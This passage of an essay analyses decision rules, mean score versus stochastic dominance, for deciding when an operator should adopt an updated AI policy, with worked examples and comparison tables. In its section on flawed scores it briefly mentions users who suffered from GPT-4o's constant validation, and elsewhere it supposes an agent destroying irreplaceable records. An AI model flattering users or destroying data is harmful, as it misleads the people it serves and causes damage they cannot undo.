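First-order dominance has the same form, except that the probabilities are known and the minimum is over utility functions. An operator can also be unsure of both the probabilities and the utility function. Suppose A's rate of serious harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5%, with any extra harms replacing useless results. If a serious harm scores −1,000, A's mean gain is between 3.5 and 7.5 points, so A passes. If some people score it at −3,000, the gain could be as low as −4.5, so the incumbent stays.

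### Whose objections count

Premise 1 is plausible, but first-order dominance lets a single utility function block an update, even one that probably nobody has. Under one such function, only excellent results have value, and serious harm is no worse than an adequate answer. A lower score for B on this function alone is enough to block it. Under another, preventing one extra serious harm in a billion tasks would justify giving up excellent results for everyone.

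An operator could consult a narrower range of views. Suppose all reasonable people score serious harm between −500 and −3,000 and agree on the other scores. If A's rate of serious harm is known to be 0.3%, they all accept A, because the break-even score is −3,750. Premise 1 therefore supports unanimity among reasonable people, which can be much less strict than dominance. But the operator then has to decide which views are reasonable.

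Premise 2 resembles the unanimity principle in social choice but is stronger. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes the unanimity principle as holding that society should prefer one option to another if every individual does. Premise 2 also rules out changes that only some individuals prefer.

Keeping the incumbent is also a decision that some people can object to. Someone who scores serious harm at −100 loses an average of 7.3 points per task when the operator refuses A. When people disagree, neither accepting nor refusing is defensible to all of them, so premise 2 doesn't decide between the two, and the argument relies on premise 3 to favor the incumbent.

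### Reasons to favor the incumbent

Bewley's theory assumes inertia rather than deriving it. Economists have since shown that a person can favor the status quo and still choose consistently. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) develops a theory of such choices that includes standard choice theory as a special case. In a model by Gerasimou (2015), the bias disappears once a person can rank every pair of options. Inertia is permissible because it can be consistent, but an operator who imposes it on millions of users needs a positive reason to do so.

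One argument for requiring dominance is that it prevents a series of switches from leaving the operator with a worse policy. Suppose an operator using C will switch whenever neither policy first-order dominates the other. It could switch from C to A, and then from A to the original incumbent, which C dominates. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from such harm by keeping the status quo unless the alternative is unambiguously better. But a weaker rule would also prevent this harm. The operator could remember its earlier policies and refuse any candidate that one of them dominates, which would block the return to the original incumbent while still allowing the change from C to A.

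Consent is another possible reason to require dominance. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, study choices that must be at least as good as a reference option. When that option is the status quo, game theorists call the requirement individual rationality. The idea is that nobody has to accept a deal that leaves them worse off. However, dominance doesn't give individual users that protection. C dominates the incumbent but could still give worse results on up to 38% of tasks. The guarantee holds only for someone who doesn't know which of the possible outcomes they will get.

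In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel argues that a bias toward existing things of value can be fully rational. This fits the users who missed GPT-4o, since they were attached to that particular model. But attachment to a particular policy is a reason against replacing it with anything, even a policy that dominates it, so it doesn't specifically support a dominance rule.

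People who can't agree could also choose the option with the better worst case, but that test is even harder for a candidate update to pass. *Admissible treatment rules for a risk-averse planner with experimental data* (Manski and Tetenov, 2007) considers a doctor or official who knows the success rate of a standard treatment and has trial data on a new one. If the new treatment could be worse, the worst-case rule always keeps the standard treatment, however large the trial. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) find that, in a class of problems where even unlimited data wouldn't reveal the true effect, the same rule can make the choice without using any of the data. An operator whose A/B test can't detect serious harm is in a similar position.

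Manski and Tetenov prefer to compare rules by regret, the gap between the best achievable result and a rule's average result. For trials with more than ten patients, the largest possible regret from a conventional 5% test was typically about five times that of the best rule. Adopting the new treatment whenever it did better in the trial came close to the best rule. The test had lower regret when the new treatment was worse, but much higher regret when it was better.

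Each of these trials had only two possible outcomes, success and failure, so a higher mean was the same as dominance. The result therefore counts against demanding strong proof before every change, whichever acceptance rule the operator uses. It doesn't show how to weigh a rare, severe harm against many small gains.

### Harm that cannot be undone

One argument for favoring the incumbent is that an operator can adopt a good candidate later but can't undo an injury that a bad one has caused, even if it withdraws the policy within a day. However, the incumbent's serious harms are also permanent, and every month of delay adds more.

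Suppose an operator handles a million tasks a month, and the incumbent seriously harms people in 0.1% of them. A candidate's rate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.25%, and the operator will learn which after using it for a month. The expected numbers of serious harms over a year are as follows.

| Decision | First month | Next eleven months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | 1,000 | 11,000 | 12,000 |
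| Switch everyone, then keep the safer policy | 1,500 | 8,250 | 9,750 |
| Try the candidate on 1% of tasks, then use the safer policy | 1,005 | 8,250 | 9,255 |

The small trial is best even for an operator who cares only about permanent harm. In 10,000 tasks, the candidate would cause about 5 serious harms if it is the safer policy and about 25 if it isn't, so the operator could almost always tell which is true. Yet a dominance rule applied to the operator's current estimates would forbid the trial, because the candidate's expected rate of serious harm is 0.15%.

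The case for refusing an update is stronger when a trial can't limit the damage. The harm may take years to appear, or a single failure may be catastrophic, as when an agent destroys irreplaceable records. The operator then can't count on learning from a few early failures, so a strict limit on the worst outcomes makes more sense.

Risk aversion doesn't generally favor refusal either. Manski and Tetenov's 2007 paper also considers a planner whose welfare is a concave function of the overall success rate. Under mild conditions, a planner who assigns probabilities to the new treatment's unknown success rate should give it to at least some people whenever its expected success rate is higher than the standard treatment's. Suppose the standard treatment works for 50% of people, the new one is equally likely to work for 80% or 30%, and welfare is the logarithm of the overall success rate. The planner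 would give the new treatment to about 42% of people.

### When the score measures utility

If the score measures utility, expected utility theory requires choosing the policy with the highest mean score. Adding a dominance requirement cannot improve the choice by that standard, and can make it worse by ruling out that policy.

Whether the objection applies depends on what "utility" means. Tarsney distinguishes two views that people often confuse. In the first, outcomes have independently specified values, such as the number of lives saved, and a rational person maximizes the average value. In the second, utility represents a person's preferences between gambles. The usual axioms then allow someone to be as averse to risk as they like, even if every life matters equally to them. A developer's score measures utility in this second sense only if someone has set it to reflect choices between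 gambles, including how much risk of serious harm an excellent result is worth. User ratings and reward models rarely meet that condition.

A defender of the mean can reply that an operator who is uncertain about utilities should average over them too. Suppose an operator assigns a 90% chance that a serious harm should score −100 and a 10% chance that it should score −20,000. The average score is −2,090, and A's mean gain is 3.3 points. If the chance of the more severe score rises to 20%, the average falls to −4,080 and A lowers the mean by 0.7 points. The operator can use these results to decide on A without requiring it to be an improvement under every possible score.

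This works fairly well for one operator's doubts, but using it to settle disagreements among users is more controversial. The calculation fixes the values of useless and excellent results for everyone and lets only the score for harm vary. Fixing a different pair of values could give one group more influence and change the verdict. Dominance avoids having to choose a pair, but it does so by letting any one group block the update.

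### The harm of keeping the incumbent

Rejecting an update prolongs whatever harm the current policy does. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model of such a delay for self-driving cars. In one scenario, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve with use, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios examined. The researchers assumed that wider use makes the cars improve faster, and they warned that one crash could cause a backlash that halts the industry.

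This is strong evidence against waiting for perfection, which a dominance rule doesn't require. If death is the worst outcome, a car that causes fewer deaths passes at the lowest threshold. It would fail a first-order test only if it did worse at some other threshold, for example because its trips took longer.

The same thing can happen with an AI policy. Suppose candidate D causes serious harm on 0.05% of tasks, half the incumbent's rate, and gives 9.9% useless, 61.05% adequate and 29% excellent results. D fails the first-order test no matter how low serious harm scores, because it gives one percentage point fewer excellent results than the incumbent. The second-order rule also rejects D unless serious harm scores −950 or lower. If each task serves a different person, keeping the incumbent would seriously harm 500 more people per million tasks than switching to D. Anyone who wants dominance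 for the sake of safety has good reason to object to these rejections.

### The order in which candidates arrive

*Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu, 2021) studies a person who considers options one at a time and keeps the current option whenever it and the new one are incomparable. A developer with a dominance rule follows the same procedure, so the order in which updates arrive matters under the second-order rule as well as the first-order one.

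The table gives expected shortfalls for A, B and C, and for the combined policy that uses the incumbent on high-risk tasks and A on all others. Lower figures are better.

| Threshold | A | B | C | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 32.8 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 33.1 |

B and C both dominate the original incumbent in the second order, but neither dominates the other, so the operator can't switch from whichever it adopts first to the other. If it adopts C, it can later move to the combined policy, which has a mean of 66.9. But the combined policy has a larger shortfall below 50 than B, so an operator that adopted B would have to keep it, with a mean of 60.9.

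If A is already in use, perhaps because the operator once accepted updates by their mean, no other policy in the table can replace it under either dominance rule. Although the rules are meant to prevent serious harm, they would block even the combined policy, which would prevent 2,000 serious harms per million tasks and lower the mean by only 0.3 points.

An operator can reduce this problem by collecting several candidates and choosing among those that dominate the incumbent. It can also keep comparing candidates with the original policy, which would let the combined policy replace B. But useless results would then rise from 2.9% to 4.9%, so users would lose some of their gains from B. The operator could even switch back and forth between B and C, since both dominate the original.

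### Flawed incumbents and flawed scores

A policy can dominate a harmful incumbent and still be unsafe. If A is in use, a candidate dominates it by causing serious harm on 0.3% of tasks, as A does, and giving excellent results slightly more often. Defenders of dominance can reply that their rule concerns changes, and that a separate standard should determine whether any policy is safe enough to use. That is reasonable, but the separate standard must then take priority. If A fails that standard, the operator has to withdraw A even when no available replacement dominates it.

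Dominance also protects nobody if the score ranks outcomes in the wrong order, as the simulated users' ratings of the chatbot therapist did. The mean has the same problem, so this isn't a reason to prefer the mean.

The problem is more serious for premise 1, because people whose values differ enough to justify a dominance rule may also rank outcomes differently. For example, some users valued GPT-4o's warmth, while others suffered from its constant validation. An operator can require dominance under each person's own ranking, but with many users almost no update will pass.

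### What each side could accept instead

Supporters of the mean and of dominance both have less extreme options. The table applies seven rules to the candidates, and its last column shows whether C may replace A under each rule when A is already in use. Serious harm scores −100 unless the table gives another figure.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | C in place of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
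| First-order dominance | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Second-order dominance | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Higher mean, with serious harm at −5,000 | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Higher mean among policies with at most 0.2% serious harm | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Higher mean, with serious harm up by at most 0.05 points | Reject | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject |
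| Dominance on safety scores only | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Someone who accepts expected utility theory would naturally choose to penalize harm more heavily. Under this approach, D gets credit for preventing harm, and C can replace A. The operator also has to state how many excellent results outweigh a serious harm. Enough of them always will, so people who think that no number of good answers can justify an extra injury will reject this approach.

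A fixed ceiling on the rate of serious harm stays the same however bad the incumbent is. But it treats all rates below the ceiling alike, so it would let serious harm double from 0.1% to 0.2% in exchange for a slightly higher mean. A limit on the increase prevents that doubling in a single update, but it can keep a harmful incumbent in place. C can't replace A under this rule because A has the higher mean. An operator can use both limits, provided that a policy above the ceiling must be replaced even if its replacement has a lower mean.

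Requiring dominance only on safety scores keeps the part of the dominance rule that its supporters most want. The operator grades only the severity of harm and requires the candidate to be no more likely than the current model to reach or exceed any level of it. A safer candidate is then not penalized for producing fewer excellent results. Chittepu and colleagues prove that a model with this property does at least as well on every weighted average of the quantiles of harm severity, provided no weight is negative. The new model would therefore count as no more harmful both for a medical service that puts nearly all the weight on the worst responses and for a general assistant that weights all responses equally.

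This rule does not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would pass. Developers have to judge helpfulness separately. The rule still rejects any increase in the rate of serious harm unless the operator adds a margin.
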